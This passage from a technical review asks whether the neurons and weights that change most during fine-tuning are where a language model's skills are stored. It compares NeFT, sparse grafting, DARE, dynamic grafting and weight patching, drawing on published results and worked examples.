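The obvious control is to mark a random 30 percent of the neurons in each layer and keep everything else the same. If the visual score rose to the same level, the ranking would have no special value. If it rose less, the cause could be either which neurons were chosen or how much of Δ was copied. In the earlier toy model, where the error signals come from a Gaussian, the top 30 percent of neurons hold about 58 percent of the total change, while a random 30 percent would hold about 30 percent.

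One could correct for this by enlarging the random set until its total change matches that of the top 30 percent, which would take about 58 percent of the neurons in this example. If the top 30 percent still transferred more of the skill, the advantage would have to come from which neurons were copied. Comparisons with the least-changed neurons need this correction even more, since copying those neurons hardly alters the base model.

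### Training only the selected neurons

Neuron-level fine-tuning predates Neuron-Fusion and addresses the question by restricting which neurons are trained. Xu and colleagues run a trial fine-tune, select the rows with the lowest cosine similarity, as described earlier, and discard the trial model. They then train the base model again on the same task, setting the gradient of every unselected row to zero so that only the selected rows change.

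The researchers applied NeFT to Llama 2 7B Chat, an openly released model from Meta, for translation and summarizing a text in another language. Software limits restricted the method to the up and down matrices, which hold 41 percent of the model's weights, so the gate weights stayed fixed. The main version of NeFT trained 9 percent of the model's weights, or about 22 percent of those it could have trained.

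BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a reference translation, were as follows for a selection of the tests:

| Task and number of training examples | All weights | All up and down weights | LoRA, rank 256 | NeFT, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, 20,000 | 22.22 | 24.35 | 27.15 | 28.70 |
| English to Chinese, 100,000 | 26.42 | 27.35 | 26.22 | 30.48 |
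| English to French, 20,000 | 26.65 | 28.70 | 33.14 | 34.86 |
| Hindi to Chinese, 4,500 | 6.21 | 9.03 | 8.64 | 10.69 |
| Hindi to French, 4,500 | 6.37 | 7.55 | 5.66 | 10.23 |
| English to Māori, 10,000 | 14.50 | 15.11 | 4.55 | 13.90 |
| English to Bosnian, 10,000 | 7.35 | 7.82 | 8.22 | 10.04 |

NeFT had the highest score in nine of the study's ten translation tests. The exception was English to Māori, where training all the weights scored slightly higher than NeFT and training all the up and down weights scored highest.

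So training only the selected neurons is enough to learn these tasks, and it usually works better than training everything. But it seems that full training was a weak baseline here and that several ways of training fewer weights would have beaten it. Training all the up and down weights, without ranking any neurons, also beat full training in all ten tests. In an early experiment, Xu and colleagues chose 100,000 neurons with a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states) and trained only those on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy in German was 80.2 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for full training.

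The comparison with LoRA also depends on the settings. Rank 256 was chosen so that LoRA and NeFT would train similar numbers of weights, but LoRA often did better at lower ranks. On Hindi to French, LoRA scored 8.00 at rank 8 and 5.66 at rank 256. On Hindi to Chinese, LoRA at rank 64 scored 10.01 while training 160 million weights. NeFT scored 9.45 with 102 million and 9.15 with 205 million, and needed 614 million to do better than LoRA.

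Restricting training to these neurons didn't reliably protect the model's other abilities. After training on Hindi to Chinese, the 9 percent version of NeFT scored only 1.22 on English to Chinese and the 12 percent version 0.05, while LoRA scored 10.82 to 13.15, depending on its rank. The same happened after training on Hindi to French, when the 12 percent version scored 0.26 on English to French and LoRA scored at least 16.90. Changing a limited set of neurons was evidently enough to ruin translation from English. This may count against the idea that harm comes mainly from small changes spread across many neurons, although NeFT froze the unselected weights and may have moved the selected ones further than full training would.

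### Are the most-changed neurons better than the least-changed?

Xu and colleagues started with the 3 percent version and added either the next most-changed neurons or the least-changed ones to the trainable set. On English to Chinese translation, adding the least-changed neurons always gave a worse result than adding the same number of highly changed ones. The score also declined as the share of least-changed neurons grew.

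This shows that the ranking contains some useful information, but not that random neurons would do badly, because the bottom of the list is an unusual group. A row can rank low because its neuron is rarely active, because its gradients keep changing sign, or because its base weights are so large that the same movement barely changes their direction. Random neurons would mostly come from the middle. Both versions also kept the top 3 percent, so the comparison didn't test whether the model could learn the task without them.

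Other results suggest that the exact choice of neurons matters little. Selecting neurons after 800 steps of the trial training gave a score of 28.51, against 28.70 when the trial continued to convergence. On a second set of English to Chinese examples, neurons chosen with the first set scored 28.57, against 28.46 for neurons chosen with the second set itself. In both cases the two selections shared 63 percent of their neurons at the 3 percent size and 75 or 76 percent at the 12 percent size. Random selections from the up and down matrices, where all the selected neurons were found, would share about 7 and 29 percent.

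The overlap means the ranking is fairly stable, but at the smaller size more than a third of the neurons differed between selections. Xu and colleagues conclude that an approximate selection is good enough. It is less useful for locating a skill, because a neuron that can be swapped for another without affecting the score can't have been necessary. Stability alone doesn't tie the neurons to translation either, since the structure of the base model also influences which rows change.

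A summarization test gives a more direct reason for caution. The researchers combined neurons selected for summarization with neurons selected for translation, making 12 percent of the weights trainable. This mixed set scored 26.05 on ROUGE-1 (a measure of how many of a reference summary's words the output contains) when summarizing English texts in Chinese, while a set of the same size selected for summarization alone scored 23.38. If the change ranking identified the best neurons for each task, replacing some of them with neurons selected for another task should have lowered the score. The mixed set also scored higher for French and Hindi texts at this size, though for French the smaller 9 percent set scored higher still, with 33.57 against 30.85.

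Training a few neurons also affects how the model uses the rest. Xu and colleagues compared models trained with different NeFT selections, such as the 3 percent and 6 percent versions. They ranked each model's neurons by a measure of their use and looked for neurons whose ranks differed between models by more than 100,000 places. Many of these neurons had not been trained, so the difference must have come from their inputs. A skill learned by training only the selected neurons may therefore still depend on unselected ones.

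### Later methods and their controls

Researchers have continued to use NeFT, but more often to train selected neurons than to find them. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), selected neurons in the Gemma model using probes instead of change scores, then trained only those neurons. It also trained each selected neuron's gate, up and down weights together, which fixes the main technical limitation of the original experiments. *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares its own method of selecting neurons with four baselines, one of which is NeFT's original ranking by cosine similarity.

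*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), a study of how to control who can use a model, tested a related ranking, based on how large a neuron's weights are to begin with rather than how much they change during training. It compared training the 5 percent of neurons with the largest weights to training a random 5 percent or the 5 percent with the smallest weights, and concluded that its selection identifies the neurons that drive adaptation to a new task. But picking 5 percent at random from the top 10 or 15 percent worked nearly as well, so here too the exact selection wasn't critical. Zhu and colleagues, who worked with single weights in reinforcement learning, found that the principal weights were the worst ones to train, so a preference for large weights doesn't carry over to every setting.

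*NeuroAda* (2025) trains a few connections in every neuron instead of selecting certain neurons. It picks the connections with the largest base weights and freezes all other weights. The method is based on the assumption that every neuron can contribute to a new task. This is compatible with good results from NeFT, because a large network may have many different sets of weights that are each sufficient to learn the same task.

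*NEX* (2026) comes closest to providing a control for copying neurons between models. The study used two Qwen3-VL models, each with an Instruct version and a Thinking version that reasons at greater length. It classified the Thinking version's feed-forward neurons as "effective" or "redundant" by their activity during reasoning, then copied the gate, up and down weights of one group at a time into the Instruct version.

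| Model | Change in accuracy with effective neurons | Change in accuracy with redundant neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +7.77 points | −0.13 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +1.99 points | −0.69 points |

Copying weights from the Thinking model was therefore not enough to improve reasoning. It mattered which neurons they came from, at least in the smaller model. The experiment would also be useful for testing change scores. C(i) would have predicted the result if the effective neurons had changed much more than the redundant ones, but not if both groups had changed by about the same amount.

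Merging methods also differ in which units they use and how they rank them. Gu, Gao and colleagues, in *NeuronMerge*, group feed-forward neurons by function, using descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and report consistent improvements when they merge models for mathematics, code and translation. Fang (2025), in *To See a World in a Spark of Neuron*, separates the weight changes into subspaces for each neuron to reduce interference between tasks. By contrast, *Multi-Modality Expansion and Retention for LLMs through Parameter Merging and Decoupling* (2025) selects individual weights, regardless of which neurons they belong to. It compares each original model with the merged one to decide which weights to use for images, sound or other inputs. It reports keeping 99 percent of the original performance, which suggests that a method can preserve a skill well without treating neurons as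 units.

*NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects false answers from the activity of feed-forward neurons, shows what a good random control might look like. For each selected set of 4 to 256 neurons, it drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer and trained the same classifier on them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size. In other comparisons, the advantage lasted only up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, and a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. Detecting false answers is a different task from transferring a skill, but Neuron-Fusion probably restores thousands of neurons in every layer, and random sets that large might do nearly as well as the selected ones.

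## Is the smallest set of weights that carries a skill the set that moved most?

One way to answer this is to search for the smallest set of weight changes that gives the base model the skill, then compare that set with the weights that moved most. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues did this for single weights instead of neurons in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). They found that a few thousand weights could be enough, and that choosing the weights that moved most was a poor way to find them. They also tested random weights, a control the Neuron-Fusion experiments lacked.

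### How grafting works

Grafting copies chosen weights from the tuned model into the base model, with no further training. A mask γ records the choice. It has one entry per weight, which is 1 if the weight takes its tuned value and 0 if it keeps its base value. The grafted model's weights are

W(γ) = γ ⊙ W_tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ W_base = W_base + γ ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The aim is to find a mask with very few ones that still gives a low loss on the task. There are far too many masks to try them all, so Panigrahi and colleagues let the entries take values between 0 and 1 and adjust them by gradient descent:

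γ = γ₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ₀) ⊙ σ(S)

Here γ₀ is a starting mask that marks the most-moved weights, S holds one adjustable number per weight, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start σ(S) is close to 0, so γ is almost the same as γ₀. Raising a weight's entry in S removes the weight from the set if γ₀ marked it and adds it otherwise. In the main experiments, the starting mask marked 0.001 percent of the weights, the search took 100 steps, and the final mask could mark up to 0.01 percent.

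The chain rule shows which weights the search favors. For an unmarked weight, gradient descent raises the entry of S in proportion to

−(∂L/∂wᵢ) × Δᵢ

which is weight attribution with the task loss L as the skill measure. Suppose one weight moved by 0.05 and the loss falls by 0.1 per unit of movement there, while another moved by only 0.01 but the loss falls by 2 per unit. The products are 0.005 and 0.02, so the search prefers the second weight, although it moved a fifth as far. A weight that didn't move at all can never join the set. Some overlap with the most-moved weights is therefore likely, but the two sets needn't be the same.

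### What the smallest grafts recovered

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa-base is a small encoder model, which means it reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate text token by token. They froze the vocabulary matrices and trained the rest with plain stochastic gradient descent.

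With 4,096 training examples per class, grafts of fewer than 8,500 weights kept at least 95 percent of the tuned model's score on all 12 tasks tested. With 64 examples per class, three of the 13 tasks fell slightly below that level, the lowest at about 93 percent.

The 95 percent figure somewhat overstates the learned graft's success, because the base model can already do part of some tasks. Copying a random 0.01 percent of the weights barely alters the base model, so the random grafts roughly show its original performance. The last column below uses them to estimate how much of the improvement from fine-tuning is recovered by the learned graft.

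| Task | Tuned model | Learned graft, 0.01% | Random graft, 0.01% | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 77.8 | all |
| AG News (topic) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 65.8 | 94% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 50.7 | 91% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 51.6 | 88% |

(The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for QQP, which uses F1, a measure that combines missed matches and false ones.)

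These results are still impressive for so few weights, but the search uses labeled examples of the task, so choosing 8,500 weights from about 85 million could itself supply some of the skill, much as training does. One could measure how much by learning a mask over random weight changes of the same size. It is somewhat reassuring that the grafted and tuned models gave the same answer 95 percent of the time on single-sentence tasks. Two models with their accuracies would agree on about 85 percent of two-way questions if their mistakes were independent. The grafted model therefore repeats many of the tuned model's mistakes, although some of these may be on questions that any model would find hard.

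The grafted models' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely than the tuned model's did. On the sentence-pair tasks, the gap between the two averaged 3.6 percentage points for the grafted models and 13.2 for the tuned model. The QNLI graft also did better than the tuned model on SNLI, a related dataset that neither had trained on (80.1 against 62.1 percent). These results give some support to Yu and Ananiadou's idea that much of Δ does more harm than good, but the grafts left out large changes as well as small ones.

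### The most-moved weights do worse

Panigrahi and colleagues compared the learned sets with equally large sets of the weights that moved most. The learned sets did much better, especially at very small sizes. They conclude that the weights that change a lot are neither a compact description of the skill nor closely tied to the task. They also report that the starting mask shares many weights with the final one. Some of this overlap comes from the procedure, which starts from the most-moved weights and makes as few changes as possible. But the starting mask has only about 850 weights, so if the final set is near its limit of 8,500, the search must have added about nine tenths of them.

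In *Localize-and-Stitch*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with a simpler search. They optimize γ = σ(S) directly and add a penalty on the number of marked weights. Across twelve language tasks, 1 percent of the weights recovered 99 percent of the tuned performance. Picking the weights that moved most requires a larger set to do as well. Their version that needs no labeled data picks weights this way and uses the top 5 percent.

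Both studies also found many useful weights outside the usual neuron rankings. Panigrahi and colleagues found their grafts mostly in the value matrices, the first matrix of the feed-forward layers and the normalization weights, which rescale the residual stream between layers. He and colleagues report that their regions concentrate in the normalization weights. RoBERTa-base has only about 38,000 normalization weights, while 1 percent of the model is about a million weights, so they presumably mean that the search selected an unusually large share of the normalization weights. C(i) leaves these weights out because each one scales one coordinate of the input to every neuron in a layer and so belongs to no single neuron.

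Even within the feed-forward layers, these results don't apply directly to neurons. A feed-forward neuron in RoBERTa-base has 1,536 input and output weights, so 8,500 weights would fill fewer than six neurons. If the chosen weights are scattered, each adds very little to its neuron's change score, so a neuron with one crucial weight could easily rank near the bottom.

BitFit trains only a model's bias terms, about 0.1 percent of RoBERTa's weights. It scored 87.8 percent on QNLI, compared with 88.0 percent for full fine-tuning. But when Panigrahi and colleagues copied the bias terms of a fully tuned model into the base model, the resulting model performed poorly. So a model can learn the task by training its biases alone, even though ordinary fine-tuning stores little of the skill in them. The same could be true of the neurons that Xu and colleagues selected for training.

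### Do tiny grafts exist in today's models?

The smallest grafts depended on the optimizer. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained RoBERTa with AdamW on SST-2 or QNLI alone, they found no sparse graft that worked well. Sparse grafts returned when they added an L1 penalty to the training loss:

loss on the task + 0.001 × Σᵢ |wᵢ − wᵢ,base|

The likely reason is that Adam spreads the change over many weights, because its steps barely depend on the size of the gradient. The penalty pulls every weight toward its base value equally hard, however far it has moved. Only weights whose changes reduce the task loss enough to overcome this pull stay away from their base values.

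Developers usually tune current language models with AdamW and without this penalty, so a skill in such a model may not fit into 0.01 percent of the weights. However, when Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW to train one model on eight tasks at once, they found separate sparse grafts without any penalty, and each graft helped mainly with its own task and similar ones. They speculate that having to do well on several tasks leads the model to store the skills separately. Instruction tuning also mixes many tasks, so it's unclear which of the two AdamW results applies better to a modern chat model.

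The original 2023 result was for a small encoder. The same study also tested GPT-2 small, a decoder (a model that generates text one token at a time). In GPT-2 small, the grafts needed up to 0.05 percent of the weights, and on three of the twelve tasks they recovered slightly less than 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's score.

In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) learned masks on Δ in four newer decoder families, including models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Their masks switch whole rows and columns on or off, which is closer to selecting neurons. They wanted to confine a behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, to as few rows and columns as possible. Training the weight changes along with the mask gave results 2.4 to 2.9 times as sparse as learning a mask alone, so ordinary fine-tuning had spread the behaviors more widely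 than necessary.

### Dropping most of the changes at random

DARE, one of the merging methods that Yu and Ananiadou tested, deletes each entry of Δ with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. An earlier study from Alibaba, *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), tested it at p = 0.9, where a random tenth of the changes survive, each at ten times its original size. The models still performed about as well as before on tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions. A version of WizardMath (a Llama 2 model tuned for mathematics) with 70 billion weights also tolerated p = 0.99, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed there.

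To see why this can work, take a row of weight changes Δ and an input x. The original shift in the row's product is Σⱼ Δⱼxⱼ. Because each term survives with probability 1 − p and grows by the factor 1/(1 − p), the average shift stays the same. The random choice adds an error with standard deviation

√(p / (1 − p)) × √(Σⱼ (Δⱼxⱼ)²)

At p = 0.9 the first factor is 3. If a row has 4,096 terms of equal size and sign, the error is 3/64, or about 5 percent of the shift. At p = 0.99 it is about 16 percent. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the error at p = 0.9 is typically about three times the shift. So either the changes in a row mostly push in the same direction on relevant inputs, or the errors of many rows average out later in the network. The method would fail if a few weights carried the skill, because at p = 0.9 each one's change would have a 90 percent chance of being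 removed and would otherwise be ten times too large.

Without the enlargement, dropping even 30 or 40 percent of the changes gave noticeably worse results. The enlargement also explains why random sets did so badly for Panigrahi and colleagues but worked for Yu and colleagues. A random graft of 1 percent keeps the changes at their original size, so it transfers only about 1 percent of the total change. Its failure doesn't prove that the randomly chosen weights were less important than average.

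Yu and colleagues compared dropping changes at random with keeping only the largest ones. Random dropping did better in most cases, and its lead grew as they deleted more. The comparison is not quite fair, because they enlarged the changes that survived random dropping but left the largest changes at their original size. When they enlarged the largest changes too, the results got much worse. With 70 percent of the changes deleted, the 7-billion-weight mathematics model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 46.7 to 0.4 percent. But if the changes follow a Gaussian distribution, the largest 30 percent make up about 58 percent of their total size, so dividing them by 0.3 makes the update almost twice its original size. Dividing them by 0.58 instead would give a better comparison.

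Random dropping also works only when most of the weight changes are below about 0.002. WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model, started from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code. WizardCoder's weights often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, and dropping just 10 percent of the differences reduced its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 63.4 percent to zero. Its weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002. Whether a model's changes look redundant can therefore depend on which earlier model it is compared with.

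DARE is weaker evidence that neurons are redundant than it first appears, because it drops weight changes at random and every neuron loses about the same fraction. At p = 0.9, a neuron with 12,288 changed weights keeps about 1,229 of those changes, each enlarged tenfold, so its change score stays about the same. A skill stored in only a few hundred neurons could therefore survive. Testing whether neurons are redundant would require dropping all the changes in randomly chosen neurons and enlarging the changes in the rest.

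### A set that works need not be the only one

Suppose we divide the entries of Δ at random into ten equal groups and multiply each group by ten. Adding any one of these groups to the base model amounts to using DARE at p = 0.9. If the model keeps the skill at that rate, any of the ten versions should have it. Someone who found only the first group might conclude that the skill was stored there, but the other nine would pass the same test, so none of the ten is the skill's only location.

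Ordinary grafts, which don't enlarge anything, hint at the same problem. Panigrahi and colleagues also chose weights with a FISH mask, which picks those with the largest Fisher information in the base model (a measure of how sensitive its output is to each weight). On QQP, a 1 percent graft chosen this way scored 75.9, close to the learned graft's 78.7, although the two sets shared only 2.3 percent of their weights. That is still about 38,000 weights, more than the 8,500 that were enough in other grafts, so both sets may have worked because they contained the same small core.

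A successful graft shows that the copied changes are sufficient: with the base model's other weights in place, they produce the skill on the test in question. To find out whether the changes are necessary, one has to do the reverse, by resetting them to their base values in the tuned model and checking whether the skill disappears. The results can differ, as in this imaginary skill that raises accuracy from 50 to 90 percent and involves two sets of changes, A and B:

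| Changes present | If either set is enough | If both sets are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A only | 90% | 50% |
| B only | 90% | 50% |
| A and B | 90% | 90% |

If A and B are each enough to produce the skill, grafting A succeeds, but resetting A in the tuned model leaves the skill intact because B remains. If both are needed, grafting A alone doesn't produce the skill, but resetting A destroys it. A researcher who ran only one test would be misled about A in one of these cases. Even if A passes both tests, another set might also produce the skill on its own, provided it contains whatever part of A is necessary.

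### Two routes to a newly learned fact

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, ran both kinds of test on facts that models learn during fine-tuning. An ordinary graft uses the same weights for the entire text. In a dynamic graft, the choice of weights can change from token to token. The method processes a sentence as follows:

1. For each token, choose which weight matrices take their tuned values, and use base values for the rest.
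2. Run the model on that token and store the attention keys and values it produces.
3. Move on to the next token, which can use the stored keys and values even if its own weights are different.

The researchers tuned four decoder models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights, using AdamW. In the main experiments, the training texts described invented films with real actors, and the models had to complete sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". A completion counted as correct if the start of the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

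They found two routes to the answer. In the first, which they call enrichment, the tuned weights add information about the film while the model processes the first actor's name, and later layers can pass that information on. In the second, recall, the tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last token, just before the model predicts the name. For some models and sentences, using tuned weights at only one of these places worked well. Using them at both nearly matched the fully tuned model.

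Nief and colleagues then tested whether the models need tuned weights at the actor's name and the last token by using base weights there and tuned weights everywhere else. Accuracy fell to almost zero in all four models, about the same as in the base models. The models therefore need tuned weights in at least one of these two places, but this test doesn't show that they need them in both. When the researchers used base weights only at the last token, three of the models failed almost completely, but GPT-2 XL did much better. They suspect that in GPT-2 XL, tokens between the name and the end of the sentence can also retrieve the fact.

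To find which matrices perform the recall, the researchers used a known weakness of language models. A model trained on "A starred in a movie with B" usually can't complete the same sentence when it starts with B. One model trained on the pairs in only one order, so it learned the task's format but not the reversed facts. Another trained on both orders. The researchers then copied matrices from the second model into the first at the last token. Copying the attention output matrices and the feed-forward layers together recovered nearly as much as copying all the attention and feed-forward weights. In Gemma and Llama, copying these matrices in only the last quarter of the layers produced most of the effect.

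The two routes also appeared when the researchers tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about real films, though each was weaker on its own. The separate routes were also weaker when the researchers lowered the learning rate and added some unrelated text to the training data. How much a single graft recovers therefore depends on how the model was trained, even for the same kind of fact. Some grafts also made the model favor common words such as "the", perhaps because mixing tuned and base weights made its predictions less certain. A graft can therefore fail because of the mixing, even when the copied weights contain the fact.

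Nief and colleagues copied whole matrices and didn't rank weights or neurons by how much they changed, so their results neither confirm nor refute the use of change scores. But they show that the same weight changes can matter at one token and be unnecessary at another, which a single score per neuron can't capture.

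## Do other methods of locating a skill pick the same neurons?

A change score depends only on the weights, so a pair of models has one list of most-changed neurons, whatever text the models process. Other methods run the models on examples of a skill and rank their parts by how much they contribute or how differently they behave. Few studies have compared the two kinds of list. Jin and colleagues made the most direct comparison and found little agreement, but they used rows of weight matrices instead of whole neurons, and other problems also make the result hard to interpret.

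### Activation patching and weight patching

Researchers usually use activation patching to find the parts of a network that matter for a behavior. They run a model on two versions of a text, one that produces the behavior and one that doesn't, then copy the activation of a single part from the first run into the second and check whether the behavior returns. To compare a base model with its tuned version, they can run both on the same text and copy the activation from the tuned model into the base model.

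A component can do well on this test without having learned anything. If an attention head collects a signal that earlier neurons produce, copying the head's activation into the base model also copies that signal, even if the head's own weights are identical in both models. To find where training stored the behavior, Sun and colleagues copy weights instead. Their method, weight patching, grafts the tuned weights of a single neuron or attention head onto the base model, which then computes all its activations itself.

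They tested the method on instruction following. They considered generated text too unstable a measure of whether one component had helped, so they built an internal measure:

1. Run the tuned model on prompts that contain an instruction, such as writing in capital letters, and on the same prompts without it.
2. Average the difference between the two residual streams at a chosen position, which gives a direction v for each layer.
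3. Keep the layer where adding v to the base model's residual stream best restores the behavior.

The signal F is the similarity between the residual stream at that layer and v. The effect of component c is then

E(c) = average over prompts of [F(base with c copied) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

For example, if F is 0.20 in the base model, 0.70 in the tuned model and 0.25 after copying one neuron, that neuron restores 0.05 / 0.50, or 10 percent, of the missing signal.

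### How three rankings can all differ

A tiny imaginary network shows why correct measurements can give different lists. It has three parts:

- Neuron P receives an input of 1 and multiplies it by a weight that training raises from 0 to 0.1.
- Head H multiplies P's output by 10 in both models. Its output is the skill signal, which is 0 in the base model and 1 in the tuned model.
- Neuron Q has a weight that training changes by 0.5, but its input is 0 on every prompt that uses the skill.

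| Part | Weight change | Activation difference | Signal restored by copying its activation | Signal restored by copying its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| H | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Neuron Q ranks first by weight change, neuron H by activation difference, and neuron P by weight patching. Q's change may matter on other prompts, and H is essential to the skill even though fine-tuning didn't change its weights.

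If ten neurons each contribute a tenth of the signal in place of P, copying the weights or activation of any one of them restores only 10 percent, while copying H's activation still restores everything. Activation patching therefore tends to favor parts that collect signals from many others.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

Exact weight patching takes a separate test for every component, which is slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate the effect with weight attribution:

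A(c) = average over prompts of [Σₚ Δₚ × ∂F/∂wₚ] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

The sum runs over the weights wₚ in component c, Δₚ is the change in wₚ, and the gradient comes from the base model. One backward pass gives the gradients for every weight.

The numerator shows how attribution differs from a change score. Take two neurons with two weights each, where the gradient of the skill signal is 1 for every weight:

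| Weight changes | Change score | Estimated effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| (0.10, −0.10) | 0.20 | 0 |
| (0.02, 0.02) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The neuron with the larger change has an estimated effect of zero because its two changes cancel. The other neuron changed a fifth as much but raises the signal.

The two measures aren't independent, though, since the estimated effect can't exceed the change score times the largest gradient:

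|Σₚ Δₚ × ∂F/∂wₚ| ≤ C(i) × maxₚ |∂F/∂wₚ|

A neuron that barely changed can have a large estimated effect only if the signal is very sensitive to its weights. Ranking neurons by weight change and by attribution would give the same order if a unit of change had the same effect on the signal in every neuron, but there's no general reason to expect that.

The optimizer affects how closely change scores match estimated effects. Imagine that fine-tuning consists of a single step that increases the skill signal, and that one neuron's gradients are all ten times as large as another's. With plain gradient descent, the first neuron's change score is ten times as high and its estimated effect a hundred times as large, so both measures rank it first. Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by the same amount, so the two neurons would have equal change scores, but the first neuron's estimated effect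 would still be ten times as large. Over a real training run, the change scores would separate again because some gradients keep their signs more consistently than others.

Weight attribution assumes that the gradient stays the same as the weights move from their base to their tuned values. This assumption can be badly wrong for a gated neuron, and the estimate can even have the wrong sign when fine-tuning switches the neuron on. Suppose a neuron's up product is 1, and copying its gate weights moves its gate product from −2 to 1. Swish has a slope of about −0.09 at −2, so the estimated change in the neuron's activation is 3 × −0.09, or −0.27, but the activation actually rises by 0.97.

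### How well the estimate matches exact patching

Sun and colleagues compared the top 1,000 neurons from weight attribution with those from exact weight patching in three Llama models.

| Model | Shared among the top 1,000 neurons | Time for exact patching | Time for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

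Two random lists of this length would share less than half a percent of their neurons, so the estimate is far better than chance even in the largest model. But about half of the neurons it picks in that model are not on the exact list. For attention heads, the overlap among the top 20 was about 66 to 68 percent in all three models.

Part of the decline may come from the fixed list length. One thousand neurons are 0.44 percent of those in the 3B model but only 0.18 percent of those in the 13B model, so the cutoff is stricter in the larger model. The exact effects may also be less reliable in a larger model, because each neuron contributes less and rounding could distort the small differences between them.

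It is unclear how many tests the neuron figures cover. The main results describe them as averages over six tasks, but the supplement says exact neuron patching was limited to some cases, and in one place it lists the compared units as the top 10 feed-forward layers.

Exact patching was too slow to use routinely on neurons, so the neurons that Sun and colleagues call "localized by weight patching" were generally identified using the estimate. This affects how to interpret most of the neuron results below.

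### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

The six tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The tasks consisted of avoiding commas, adding a title, dividing the text into sections, using quotation marks, highlighting a given number of sections and writing in capital letters. Sun and colleagues left out the other IFEval tasks because their directions v were too weak for reliable analysis, so the findings may not apply to instructions without a clear internal signal.

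For the signal layer, they chose the layer that best restored the behavior, usually layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model. Weights above this layer can't affect the signal, so for later components they measured how close the base model's next-token predictions came to the tuned model's.

On the capital letters task, activation patching gave its highest ranks to heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. The weight-based ranking favored neurons in early layers, and the two lists had little in common. The researchers then removed the highest-ranked components from the tuned model and, separately, copied them into the base model:

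| Components | Removed from the tuned model | Copied into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads before the signal layer, ranked by activation patching | Performance falls sharply | Little recovery |
| Neurons before the signal layer, ranked by weight | Performance falls further | Much more recovery |
| Heads after the signal layer | Some are important | Little recovery |
| Neurons after the signal layer | Performance falls rapidly | Large recovery |

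Sun and colleagues interpret this as a division of labor in which early neurons produce the signal, heads in the middle layers gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text. The early neurons seem to work as a group. Removing a fairly small set of them could make the behavior collapse, although no single neuron accounted for it. The effects of later neurons added up more gradually.

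They found a similar pattern on the title task in all three models. Less detailed tests of Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models also fit the distinction between neurons and heads. On the 8B model, measuring the change in output predictions instead of the internal signal identified nearly the same components, so the ranking doesn't depend heavily on the choice of v.

The comparison between heads and neurons is uneven. The researchers copied up to 5 percent of each, but in the 3B model, 5 percent of the neurons hold four times as many weights as the query and output parts of 5 percent of the heads. The heads' key and value weights stayed at their base values, so any part of the behavior stored there would not have been copied. Still, the weight-ranked neurons recovered more of the behavior than the random selections used as a control.

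Testing one component at a time can also miss changes that work only together. A neuron in an early layer that learned to produce a new signal and one in a later layer that learned to respond to it could both rank low.

Sun and colleagues also started from the 20 heads ranked highest by activation patching and traced the neurons that supply each one. Averaged over heads and tasks, 34 to 37 percent of the top 200 suppliers, depending on the model, were also among the top 200 neurons in the direct ranking. This overlap is far greater than chance would produce and supports the idea that the two methods find different stages of the same process. However, both neuron rankings multiply the same weight changes by closely related gradients, so they would share some neurons even if that idea were wrong.

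### One change score for many tasks

Sun and colleagues don't compare any of these lists with the most-changed neurons. Their supplement plots the average relative change by layer and by matrix type, but not each neuron's change against its effect. That comparison would take little extra work because weight attribution already uses every Δ.

Their results rule out perfect agreement, because the change score gives one ranking for all six tasks and the highest-ranked neurons differed a good deal among them. Copying the 2,000 early neurons found for one task usually helped that task most. If the six lists had no neurons in common, a single list of the same length could share at most one sixth of its neurons (17 percent) with each of them on average. The real lists overlap somewhat, so the limit is higher, but a change score doesn't show whether a neuron helps with capital letters or with titles.

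This matters less if the aim is to find everything that instruction tuning stored. One could check whether each of the most-changed neurons appears on the list for at least one of many tasks. A neuron that appears on none of them might support an untested behavior, or it might have changed for a reason unrelated to any skill.

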